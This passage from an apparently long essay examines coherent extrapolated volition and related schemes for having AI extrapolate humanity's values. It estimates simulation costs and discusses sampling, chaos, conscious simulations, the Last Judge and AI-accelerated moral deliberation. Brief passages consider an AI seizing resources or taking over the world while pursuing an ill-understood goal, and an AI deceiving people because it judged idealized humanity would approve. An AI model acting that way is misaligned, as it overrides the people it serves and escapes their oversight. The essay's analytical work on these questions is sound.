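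The AI is supposed to reason about this process without running it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of estimating U, because mathematicians have a theorem that closely estimates the number of primes below any large number without counting them, but no known theorem predicts where centuries of moral thought would end up.

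If the scheme worked, it would be the most extreme shortcut available, because the deliberation would take no wall-clock time. Christiano's summary, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, presents it partly as a response to urgency. People facing a possible catastrophe could concentrate on surviving and leave the philosophy to a hypothetical person "on a more relaxed schedule".

In the discussion under that summary, one reader pointed out that the AI might have to run the process in practice, even if not in principle, and might "eat the universe" to get enough computing power. It might also do a lot of damage before it understood its goal. An AI that doesn't yet know what U rewards can still see that resources would help, but it can't tell which ways of getting them are acceptable. A reply argued that an AI able to take over the world for the sake of U could probably also work out that it should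 avoid destroying anything in the process. That may be right, but it requires the AI to understand U rather well early on.

Another reader objected to Christiano's argument that the AI would at least avoid things people can already tell would be bad according to U, such as torture, because it could follow any reasoning that people can. The reader imagined replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition would then begin with a search for the brain data that match the fingerprint. It would still pick out the same person, and torture would still be bad according to U, but the AI couldn't discover this from the definition alone. The reply was that the AI could borrow the models people have of one another, or just ask them. The reader doubted that it could ask a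 useful question about torture when nobody had been able to define the word formally.

The objection shows that a goal can be perfectly precise and still give an AI almost no guidance on what to do. It doesn't prove that the original definition would be just as opaque, since real brain data contain far more usable information than a hash.

Christiano later said he changed the scheme mainly because an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried, though less, that people in an environment so unlike the real world might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. He had already accepted in 2012 that people who found themselves beside an infinitely powerful computer would realize they were hypothetical, and that this might change their moral views.

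The newer version appears in the first technical report of ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. The report is about getting an AI to reveal what it knows, and *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* discusses the section that applies this to choosing actions. In this version, the AI has to predict people who live in the real world under its protection and can pass the judgment on to their later selves. These predictions should be easier, because an AI needs to understand people and the near future anyway. But the chain of later selves could lead into improbable futures that the AI has no other reason to understand. Christiano also saw that people who came to regret part of their past might hide this if reporting it would lead the AI to choose a future in which they never existed.

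The change makes the machine route more like ordinary deliberation. The AI protects people and gathers resources while they make up their minds, so the scheme no longer gets a finished set of values before anyone has deliberated.

### The cost of a full simulation

Yudkowsky and Christiano both define the right answer as whatever some process of reflection would yield. An AI can find that answer by simulating the reflection or by predicting its result with less computation. A simulation still includes all the thinking, so the time it saves depends on how fast the machine can run it. Prediction could skip most of the thinking, but it requires a reliable way to tell where the thinking would lead.

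*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a LessWrong post that criticized Christiano's scheme, seems to offer a way around both. Researchers would work out the procedure by which human brains make choices, idealize it by its own standards, and give the result to the AI, without simulating any philosophers. But to idealize the procedure by its own standards, somebody has to predict which changes people using it would endorse after reflection. A good theory of this kind would make extrapolation very fast, but developing the theory might take any length of time.

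The cost of simulation is easier to estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to do what a brain does. He found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and gave a probability of less than 10% to a requirement above 10²¹. Fifty years is about 1.6 × 10⁹ seconds, so for everyone alive the total is

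8 × 10⁹ people × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 1.6 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 10³⁴ operations

If all the world's AI chips together performed 10²² operations a second, the run would take about 40,000 years. Running it for a sample of 1,000 people would take about two days.

The actual stock of chips is larger than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts it at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. The data date from January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. On paper, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the world total is about 3 × 10²² operations a second. The table uses that total and assumes that the chips do nothing else.

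| Operations per second per brain | 8 billion people for 50 years | 1,000 people for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 135 years | 9 minutes |
| 10¹⁵ | 13,500 years | 15 hours |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.3 million years | 2 months |
| 10²¹ | 13 billion years | 1,700 years |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, simulating everybody would take longer than MacAskill's 10,000-year reflection. Even the row that needs the least computation is slower than having people live through the fifty years themselves.

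The 13,500-year job would take far less time if computing kept growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, the chips could finish the job in just under nine years, with most of the work done in the last two. By then the stock would have grown about 15,000-fold. The chips in the January estimate already need over 10 gigawatts, which The Decoder compares to twice the consumption of New York City. Without better efficiency, the final stock would use as much power as 30,000 New Yorks, so it would be rash to plan on this growth.

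The figures for 1,000 people look much better, but they are probably too optimistic. Carlsmith was estimating what it takes to match the brain's abilities, and copying a particular person's mind closely enough to predict their moral views might take far more. He also assumed that memory and communication would keep up with the arithmetic, which they often don't in practice. For example, he mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step. At that size, 1,000 brains would need about eight times the fast memory of 15 million H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each.

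Communication between chips sets another limit. To simulate fifty years in 15 hours, each simulated brain has to run about 30,000 times faster than a real one, spread over some 15,000 chips. If the simulation advances in steps of a millisecond, roughly the length of a nerve impulse, each step has to finish in about 34 billionths of a second, in which light travels ten metres. The chips would have to both calculate and exchange results in that time, which looks unrealistic. Extra chips stop helping at some point, because each state of the brain depends on the last one and the steps have to run in order.

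At a more modest hundred times human speed, the fifty years would take six months. On Carlsmith's central figure, simulating the 1,000 people would take about 50,000 H100 equivalents, if the memory problem could be solved. That is 3% of the 1.7 million that OpenAI had in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. For a small sample, the amount of arithmetic is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. A harder problem is that nobody knows how to build an accurate model of even one person's moral thinking.

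### What a sample leaves out

Pollsters routinely use samples of 1,000, which are large enough for some purposes. If 80% of humanity would hold some view after reflection, a random sample of 1,000 would usually come within 2.5 percentage points of the right figure. But a sample that size can easily miss small groups. A view that one person in 10,000 holds has about 800,000 supporters worldwide, and there is a 90% chance that none of them would be in the sample. Missing such groups matters more for CEV than for an election, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to give weight to strong feelings and listen carefully for objections.

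The sample also loses most of what "grown up farther together" was meant to capture. A thousand people simulated for fifty years with only each other for company would form a community the size of a village. They might never encounter an argument that spreads quickly in a world of billions, and they would probably lack exceptional people. If a moral insight depends on a kind of thinker found once in ten million people, only about one sample in 10,000 would include one.

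Simulating a single village also poses a statistical problem. Opinion polls work because respondents are mostly independent of one another, but one charismatic villager could change everybody's mind. A village of any size therefore gives only one example of how a history might go. To find out how much the conclusions vary, the AI would have to run many villages with different members and different accidents. On the table's central figure, a hundred villages would take two months, compared with 15 hours for one. That is still quick, and it would be a better use of computing power than one larger village, but it would produce a set of village opinions, not the extrapolated volition of humankind.

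### Predicting where reflection would lead

An AI that could predict the result wouldn't need to simulate the villages. Astronomers can give the date of an eclipse a century ahead without calculating every hour in between. Other processes seem to be what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds the result much faster than going through the steps. Even some very short computer programs appear to be like this, and people are much more complicated. If moral reflection is irreducible, predicting its result accurately would take about as much computation as simulating it.

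Nobody has shown that moral reflection is irreducible. Even an irreducible process can be predictable in outline. Physicists can't follow every molecule in a balloon, yet they can calculate the pressure from a few measurements. The broad conclusions of moral reflection, which CEV would have to predict, may be predictable in this way, or they may depend on details such as who read which book first.

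Chaos is a different problem, which more computing power can't solve. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. If, for illustration, the error in a forecast of someone's opinions doubled every month, measuring the person's brain a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 20 months, out of the fifty years that Yudkowsky had in mind. He accepted that quantum effects make it impossible to simulate people perfectly, whatever the computing power. He also said that an accident as small as a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the destiny of the species.

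He replied that the AI doesn't need to predict individuals. It might be able to predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something, without knowing which ones. Insurers do something similar when they forecast the number of car accidents in a country. He thought such predictions could be enough for writing the next version of the procedure and for what he called emergency first aid, a limited set of measures that nearly everyone would want.

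This works if the errors in predicting different people mostly cancel out, and people who grow up together tend to go wrong together. Let σ be the standard deviation of the AI's error for one person, and ρ the correlation between the errors for any two people. The variance of the error in the average of n people is then

σ² × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

With n at 8 billion, the first term in the brackets is almost zero, but the second doesn't shrink as n grows. For a view that about 80% of people would share, σ is about 0.4 if the AI can't tell the supporters from the opponents. To get Yudkowsky's range of 78% to 82% at 99% confidence, ρ has to be below about 0.0004. Even a ρ of 0.01 widens the range to between 70% and 90%.

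One unexpected religious revival or persuasive book could produce a correlation of that size. Only surprises count towards ρ, because the AI can allow for shared influences that it foresees, but there would be plenty of surprises over fifty years. A range of 70% to 90% might still justify first aid. Where people are more evenly divided, a range that wide could include opposite answers, and Yudkowsky would have the AI leave those options open.

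He also guessed that people's volitions are more likely to converge where the need is more obvious. That seems plausible, but it limits how useful the shortcut is. Prediction would be most reliable on questions like whether to prevent a plague, where people hardly need an AI to tell them what they would want after fifty years of thought, and least reliable on the disputed questions that made people want a long reflection.

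### What counts as a good enough approximation

It would be hard to judge the accuracy of an approximate answer, because there is no record of humanity's finished reflection to compare it with. Researchers could test whether the AI correctly predicts how a group's views change over a week or a year. A failure would be informative, but a success would be much weaker evidence that the AI can predict changes over fifty years, just as an accurate forecast for tomorrow is little evidence that a forecast for next winter will be right.

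Christiano answered that the AI doesn't need an exact prediction or a separate definition of a good approximation. It can treat U as an unknown quantity and choose the action with the highest expected value, given all its information. This is a reasonable answer and the standard way to make decisions under uncertainty, but the result will still depend on the AI's starting assumptions about how people reason, and nobody will be around to check those assumptions against how people actually reason and correct them. In the case of the hash, the AI's uncertainty about U would be well defined, but the AI would have no information that torture is bad.

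Simplifying the model of a person can also change the answer, even when the simplification looks purely technical. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, so a designer might leave hunger out. But the ability to suffer from things like hunger is part of what makes people care about others, so a model without it might judge with less compassion. As a compromise, the designer could let the simulated person get hungry but make no decisions until they have eaten. Any of these options is a moral choice, and so is the length of the run. The post points out that people have no strong intuitions about how long to run a simulation, even though they have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years.

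The post also raises Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people optimize for it. An AI that maximizes an approximate utility function is likely to end up where the approximation is most wrong. Yudkowsky's version is less exposed to this because he wanted the AI to look for something acceptable across the range of possible volitions, not for the single best outcome. An AI that only gives first aid can work with cruder predictions, but it leaves more of the thinking for people to do afterwards.

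### When the model may be a person

A simulation detailed enough to predict someone's moral views might itself be conscious. If so, the full run would create 8 billion people and put each through fifty years of life, or 400 billion years in total, including the usual grief and boredom. They might then be switched off. Even the sample of 1,000 would involve 50,000 years of experience. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious, but a project meant to find out what is right can't easily ignore the possibility.

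Yudkowsky pointed out that people can imagine each other, at least roughly, without creating new people in their heads. An AI could likewise use only models too simple to be conscious. These would also need less computation, so the extrapolation would finish sooner. But he accepted that this restriction might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals, and again hoped that predictions about the whole population would be good enough.

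He found it more worrying that the restriction might bias the results. Averaging over billions of people doesn't help if every model is wrong in the same direction. If a mind has to be able to suffer to understand why suffering matters, models that can't suffer could all be wrong about that.

Christiano's scheme avoids the problem only while the AI reasons about the hypothetical people from a distance. The more closely it has to follow their thoughts to get the answer right, the more its reasoning looks like a simulation of them. Nobody knows where reasoning about people becomes simulating them, and CEV can't simply be used to find out, because the AI would need the answer before it knew which simulations it was allowed to run. Yudkowsky himself listed what counts as a sentient simulation among the questions that the restriction might prevent the AI from extrapolating, and he deferred the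 issue to a later year.

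## The time needed to specify, check and accept a computed answer

Faster chips do little to shorten the work that comes before and after extrapolating humanity's values. Even if researchers learn how to model people's moral thinking and the extrapolation takes an afternoon, they first have to define the procedure exactly and build an AI they can trust to carry it out. Afterwards, somebody has to decide whether the AI may act on the result.

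### What has to come before CEV

Yudkowsky came to think that CEV was a bad goal for anyone's first very powerful AI. His later article on the website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue a complicated goal. An AI carrying out CEV would work on its own at a task with no natural end, which is harder to make safe than a single limited job. CEV also revises its own method in rounds, which complicates it further, and even a phrase like "know more" has no ready technical meaning. Yudkowsky thought designers might have to build a system that learns goals from people, then one on top of it that reliably grasps what people mean, and only then add CEV. They couldn't properly test the upper layers until the lower ones worked, so a bigger team wouldn't necessarily finish much sooner.

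He suggested starting with what he called a Task AGI, a general AI that does limited jobs for people. Its makers would use it for a pivotal act, a relatively simple action that gets humanity out of immediate danger. They could then make CEV the goal of their second AI. He thought this order was wiser if general AI was 20 years away or less. Starting with CEV would make sense only if the idea turned out to be simpler than it looks and people had an unusually long time to prepare.

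Building a different AI first and using it to make the world safe adds a project to the start of the machine route, and Yudkowsky's 2004 estimate of some years for a first version doesn't include it. Ord's strategy also puts safety before reflection. If both routes require safety first, the time needed to reach it is no reason to prefer either.

*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* defends the same order and expresses little worry about the second step. It argues that a team able to end the danger without killing everyone must be very competent and unusually sane, and that there are many good ways to leave room for moral growth afterwards. But the two steps may be hard to separate. EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes an objection to Ord's strategy, that making humanity safe requires decisions about matters the reflection was meant to consider, such as global governance and cognitive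 enhancement. A pivotal act has the same problem, since whoever performs it will probably have a lot of influence over who controls advanced AI afterwards.

### A flaw that testing wouldn't find

The definition of CEV can also contain moral mistakes that are easy to miss. One way to combine people's extrapolated wishes is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which representatives of different views bargain with one another. The model is attractive because a small group that cares intensely about one issue, such as animal welfare, can concentrate its influence there. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to the original version, in which each representative has a random chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails.

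Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Score a good future as 1, an empty one as 0 and the hell as −100. If there is no deal, everyone else can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99% would do slightly better to give that 1% the entire future in exchange for a promise not to build the hell. If only one person in a thousand had such wishes, the others would have an expected value of 0.9 without a deal, so the threat would still be worth about a tenth of the future.

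A random draw looks fair, and a program could carry it out perfectly, so ordinary software tests wouldn't catch the problem. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who might miss it, potentially including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that CEV probably wasn't a good move for unenhanced humans, even if they had a long time to deliberate. That is much more pessimistic than his advice to build a limited AI first. If he is right, preparing for CEV may include making people more intelligent, and nobody knows how long that would take.

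*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests a possible repair: the AI would count a preference about another person only if it expressed concern for that person's well-being or if that person approved of counting it. This would exclude the preferences of people who want a hell for its own sake. It might not exclude those of a zealot who believes that suffering will save the sinner's soul, so the designers would have to define well-being carefully and then search for flaws again.

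### Distance and the Last Judge

Once the AI has an answer, the time needed to check it depends on how far the answer is from what people already think. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated volition to your present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, the answer would seem obvious, but only after a long education and a lot of argument. At a long distance, your present self would find the answer incomprehensible, which is different from finding it shocking.

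A short-distance result might take an hour to explain, while a medium-distance one could take years. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Even if he absorbed a crash course, he would need years before he could say how to program a safe superintelligence. A computer might predict his eventual answer in seconds, but he would still need the course to judge the prediction.

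Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome before the AI acted and could only answer yes or no, not ask for changes. Arbital explains this limit using the ancient Greeks as an example. If they had built a CEV machine and looked at its output, they would have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and might have been tempted to add some. If they had refused to look, an unforeseen error might have turned their world into paperclips. Such a judge might catch the error without letting the programmers impose their own preferences. In one version, the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that no other information gets out.

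This protection makes mistakes slow to fix, because the programmers learn that the judge said no but not why. Yudkowsky would allow them at least three tries, and thought they should rethink their whole strategy after a failure. With many more tries, they could keep going until they got an answer they liked. Even an honest team that needed a dozen tries would probably end up with the first version whose flaws were hidden. If each serious attempt took five years, three would take fifteen, and the team couldn't save time by submitting a hundred versions at once.

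Yudkowsky also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but even most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. Others would be appalled that federal law had forced the issue on every state. A judge from 1800 would quite likely have vetoed this future, and much of what horrified him would have been moral progress.

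If a computed answer is close to people's present views, they can check it quickly, but they could probably have reached it themselves before long. An answer far from those views could teach them much more, but to check it competently they would first have to do much of the reflection they hoped to skip.

An unprepared judge's verdict on a distant future is weak evidence of whether that future is good, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the judge rejects 95% of terrible futures, and also 90% of excellent ones because they look just as strange. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, a "no" raises the probability that the future is terrible from 50% to only about 51%. A "yes" is more informative, raising the probability that the future is excellent to about 67%, but that is still too low to justify committing humanity to it.

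The judge could study for ten years before deciding whether to accept the answer. If the AI chose the reading list, though, the judge's acceptance might show only that the AI was persuasive. If the judge studied independently, the ten years would be ordinary human reflection, and no one else would have made any progress.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that adding a judge doesn't remove the urgency of working out what goal to give the AI. According to the post, there is no reliable way yet to tell a good goal from one that would lead to something far worse than extinction if an AI achieved it, so a judge can't be expected to tell them apart either.

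### Cheaper ways to check

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. No computer today can find the prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but a phone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. In an example from Yudkowsky, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would find a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. If a machine suggested the simpler plan, the person could see within a minute that it was better. Some moral discoveries may also be easier to check than to make, particularly where someone has overlooked a fact or contradicted themselves.

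Longer moral arguments can't be checked with a simple test like multiplication. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that people invent new kinds of valid argument and also new ways to rationalize what they already want to believe. People who can't evaluate the reasoning can't tell the two apart, so they have to choose which experts to trust. Many communities refuse to act on long chains of hypotheticals, partly because such chains can conceal self-serving motives. This caution makes some sense, because if an argument has fifty steps and each is independently 99% likely to be sound, the chance that all are sound is only about 60%.

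It might be better to check the method than the answer. People could examine the AI's procedure and test it on easy cases, then trust it on the hard ones, as they trust a calculator with sums they can't do themselves. Yudkowsky's general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. Before irrevocably starting the AI, he wanted the programmers to verify that it was significantly better than them at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He tentatively thought that a good theory of safe AI would specify which checks were enough and whether they had to include a Last Judge.

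The theory may offer less than he hoped. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that certifying that an AI will meet its target across open-ended use is generally infeasible, because the general problem quickly becomes computationally hard. These are worst-case results, and some restricted systems may still be easy to check. Programmers routinely prove things about particular programs that no general method could prove about all programs. But CEV is about as open-ended as a task can be, so it is unlikely to be an exception. A certificate also wouldn't have helped with the parliamentary model, where the mistake was in the target.

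Some parts of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) are easier to check than others. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, note that CEV presupposes accuracy and competence when it refers to what people would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster". Researchers can already measure an AI's accuracy, for example by scoring its forecasts. They have no similar way to measure whether it has correctly worked out the people we wish we were, which is the part of the definition with the most moral content.

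The judge could also be asked only to veto disasters, which takes less understanding than endorsing a plan for the future. Fred the hunter-gatherer doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips. A Last Judge could catch failures of that kind in an afternoon, and Yudkowsky argued that a veto would leave humanity no worse off than before. That is true only while waiting is safe, which is another reason to deal with the immediate danger first.

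A quick veto is a good safeguard against a future full of paperclips but a poor one against moral error, because subtler cases are much harder to judge. Yudkowsky imagined a future where the AI takes infants' wishes at face value and the infants grow into something other than human adults. The judge sees weeping parents alongside wise-sounding philosophical justifications. Yudkowsky expected that this wouldn't happen, because he thought it would be wrong, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get all ten right.

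The checking could also be left to a machine. In case most people would still be selfish after extrapolation, Arbital suggests computing a separate CEV for the people who contributed to the project and giving it a yes-or-no vote on everyone's CEV. If the vote is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out whatever parts of them would ignore other people's welfare if they had the power to, and holds a second vote. If that fails too, the AI shuts down. These judges would have done as much simulated reflecting as the people whose answer they were judging, so the distance between the judges and the answer would be less of a problem, and the whole check would run at machine speed. But the same software would produce both the answer and the judges, so if its model of moral growth were wrong, the judges might well share the mistake and approve the answer.

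### Agreeing before the answer exists

People may accept a computed answer sooner if they agree to the procedure in advance. Yudkowsky compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would want an AI built to believe the other's figure, and neither would be happy with a compromise, but both might accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence. People who disagree about morality might likewise accept CEV while each expects it to support their view. They would find it harder to agree after seeing whose views the result rejected.

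People could reach this agreement while engineers were still building the AI, so it needn't add to the total time. But they would first have to agree on whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky chose everyone now alive, weighted equally, as the obvious option for people to agree on. A commenter on the Arbital page replied that others might want to include everyone who has ever lived, or future generations, or to weight people by their present influence, and that none of these options is obvious enough to settle the argument. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to obstruct the project.

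Even if everyone agreed on the procedure, some people would probably object to the outcome. Physicists can repeat a measurement they doubt, but someone who had accepted coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and then disliked its answer would have only the AI's claim as evidence that they would eventually have agreed with it. Formal public ratification would take more time.

### CEV as a breathing space

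Yudkowsky expected CEV to deal with emergencies and leave options open where people's wishes differ, so people would decide many questions themselves. For example, it would stop anyone from turning humanity into paperclips but let people choose their own pizza toppings.

He imagined that if people chose to go on living under CEV for a while, it would set background rules, more like laws of nature than laws passed by a parliament. One such rule at present is that people age, weaken and slowly lose brain cells, and he hoped for a better one. There should be few enough rules for people to learn them all in a reasonable time. He left these details out of the first version because they were guesses, and because CEV could work them out if people wanted them.

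The breathing space would end with people voting directly. At first, someone's immediate decision would have some influence, but their extrapolated volition might overrule it if their future self would be horrified. As people became wiser and better informed, their decisions would conflict less with their volitions, until their direct votes could determine the outcome. Yudkowsky thought this change would happen gradually and follow from the definition, so the programmers wouldn't need to add a special rule or choose a date. He didn't say how long it would take, and because it depends on real people growing up, a faster computer wouldn't necessarily make it happen much sooner.

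During that time, he didn't want the AI to argue with people or show them its reasoning, because he thought they should invent their own philosophies. Otherwise they might one day ask their extrapolated volitions for an answer and learn that the only method they knew was to ask their extrapolated volitions. This is a sensible worry, but withholding the AI's reasoning could make moral deliberation slower. If the AI found a good argument that people would otherwise take two hundred years to discover, it wouldn't share it.

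In this form, CEV looks much more like the Long Reflection, with an AI keeping people safe while they think. It also largely avoids the checking dilemma, because a short list of emergency measures is a short-distance result that a judge could understand, so it might produce some actionable values quickly. But people would still have to answer most of the hard questions, and any estimate of how long the machine route takes should include the years they spend doing so. One-shot extrapolation avoids those years only if someone is willing to act on distant answers that nobody has properly checked.

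Other designs more openly leave the choice of a final goal to people. *Making progress on the what alignment target should be aimed* calls such a system a PlaceHolder AI. It might, for example, defer the choice to a political process that powerful governments have agreed on. The post argues that studying possible goals remains urgent with any such system, because somebody eventually has to pick one. A placeholder could still be useful if it gave people more time to study them, although it could also allow a hasty political process to choose a bad goal.

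### CEV in recent research

Recent papers that discuss CEV mostly contrast it with their own proposals. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls it a historical precursor of its own work on AI that helps people flourish. The paper proposes pursuing practical goals throughout the development and use of AI, with many different groups deciding what flourishing means for them. It doesn't assume that these ideas can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint. If no such endpoint exists, people will have to act without one and judge whether their values are good enough for the decision at hand.

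Kazeev and Phan share Yudkowsky's view that an AI shouldn't simply follow people's present preferences, but object that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. They would train AI to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and leave room above this "floor" for people to differ. If an AI concluded that idealized humanity would approve of a well-meant deception, it would deceive people under CEV but not under their proposal. Developers can start testing for the floor today, which is a great practical advantage. But it covers much less than CEV, since an honest, competent and law-abiding AI would still need someone to tell it what kind of future to help build.

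Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reject the search for a hidden common goal. They think CEV implies that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our better selves would reject. This is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, but their alternative doesn't depend on this criticism. They argue that societies already function despite deep disagreements because courts, legislatures and shared norms keep conflicts under control, and that people can strengthen these without first finding out what everyone would want on reflection.

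## How much of moral deliberation AI can speed up

Supporters of AI-accelerated deliberation want people to reach their own moral conclusions, but sooner than they could unaided. The hope that AI could fit a thousand years of moral progress into a few rests on three premises:

1. AI will make cognitive labour (the work of thinking) abundant.
2. Moral progress is slow mainly because such labour is scarce.
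3. People can take up the results as fast as they arrive.

*For A Deep Reflection* argues for the abundance. It also argues that careful thought improves big decisions, but this is a weaker claim than the second premise. It barely discusses how people would take up the results. Uptake depends on human attention and institutions, and could go wrong even if AI were brilliant at ethics.

### Abundant thinking

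The claim that AI workers will be abundant comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They estimated in 2025 that AI models of a given ability were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, while the computing power available to run them grew about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, so the AI workforce could grow about 600 times faster.

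They also consider a conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches the combined output of human researchers. AI research effort then grows only fivefold a year, which still multiplies it by about ten million over the decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of technological progress at present rates. The gain is so much smaller than the increase in effort because of two kinds of diminishing returns, which appear in their formula for the rate of progress:

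g = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. They set β at 2.4, because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. They assume λ is 0.75, because people who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work. With that value, a hundred times the effort makes research only about 30 times faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect institutions to keep up. During the pandemic, the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce meetings at least 15 days ahead. They also imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite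 different and much riskier. Their paper, which supplies the first premise, therefore also gives a reason to doubt the third.

The growth figures are also about technology. The value of β comes from productivity data for the whole economy, and even that estimate depends on the assumed λ. There are no productivity statistics for ethics. The paper's list of the past century's political and philosophical developments includes feminism, decolonisation and animal rights, but also the spread of fascism and Maoism. Ten times as much such change wouldn't necessarily mean ten times as much moral progress.

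The formula does help to show that moral progress can be slow for lack of thinkers, as the second premise claims, only if λ is high in ethics. If λ were 0.75, ten million times more thinking would make moral progress about 180,000 times faster, before allowing for the easy discoveries running out. With a λ of 0.25 it would be 56 times faster, and with a λ of 0.1 only five times.

Adding more AIs could speed up deliberation only a little if they mostly think alike. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a website where AI agents deliberate in people's place. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions in a discussion began with the same phrase. But MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that part of the apparent duplication among human researchers may really be a fall in average ability as the profession expands. That would not happen with copies of an AI, since the millionth is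 as able as the first.

### Whether moral progress is short of thinkers

Thinking may have been scarce, since hardly anyone was free to do it for most of the three thousand years of progress that Ord points to. The thinking may also have been poor. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Bostrom's speculation that human brains are so unsuited to philosophy that even the most celebrated philosophers resemble dogs walking on their hind legs. If so, better minds might solve problems that people have failed to solve for centuries.

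Some questions are also so new that few people have worked on them. If AIs turn out to have moral standing, it seems they should have political representation, but one vote per copy would give most of the power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. AIs that did a few thousand years' worth of thinking about this might well find a better rule.

The record on two older questions is less encouraging, because somebody had made the argument long before most people acted on it, if they ever did. Aristotle defended slavery partly in answer to people who already held that it was contrary to nature, more than two thousand years before most countries abolished it. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, but factory farms now slaughter over 70 billion chickens a year.

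One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks technology led people to act better without making them much better underneath. In this account, machines made slaves less useful to the rich, and television made it riskier for public figures to be seen behaving badly. This goes too far, since abolitionists campaigned against slavery while plantations were still very profitable. But if it is even partly right, AI could do more for chickens by helping to make a cheap, tasty meat substitute than by finding another argument against eating them.

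*For A Deep Reflection* argues that if more reflection wouldn't improve big decisions, less probably would, because it would be a strange coincidence if people already did exactly the right amount. Hardly anybody wants less. This is a good answer to someone who thinks reflection is useless, but more thinking could help moral progress even if a lack of it isn't the main reason progress is slow.

### Dai's objection and Ord's reply

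Dai is more pessimistic. He chose the flaws that motivate his proposed Long Self-Correction because they seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. One is that people care a great deal about status and power, which one person can usually gain only at another's expense. He thinks morality in practice is a kind of status game that discourages careful philosophy in most places. Another is that people are easily led astray by flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical systems. His examples of these systems are Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of self-interest, and dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union.

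More arguments wouldn't change these motives, and people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones might be worse off with a thousand new ones a day. Dai adds that nobody understands the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to fix many of these flaws, even in principle. This is a particular problem for AI-accelerated deliberation, because it is hard to train an AI to do something well if you can't say what doing it well involves.

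His evidence is easier to dispute. His example of people who trusted their own judgment too much while trying to do good is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give his fortune away. One commenter attributed the collapse to fraud and bad incentives. Another thought it showed that people already have a workable moral framework, since it wouldn't have happened if Bankman-Fried had followed the rules.

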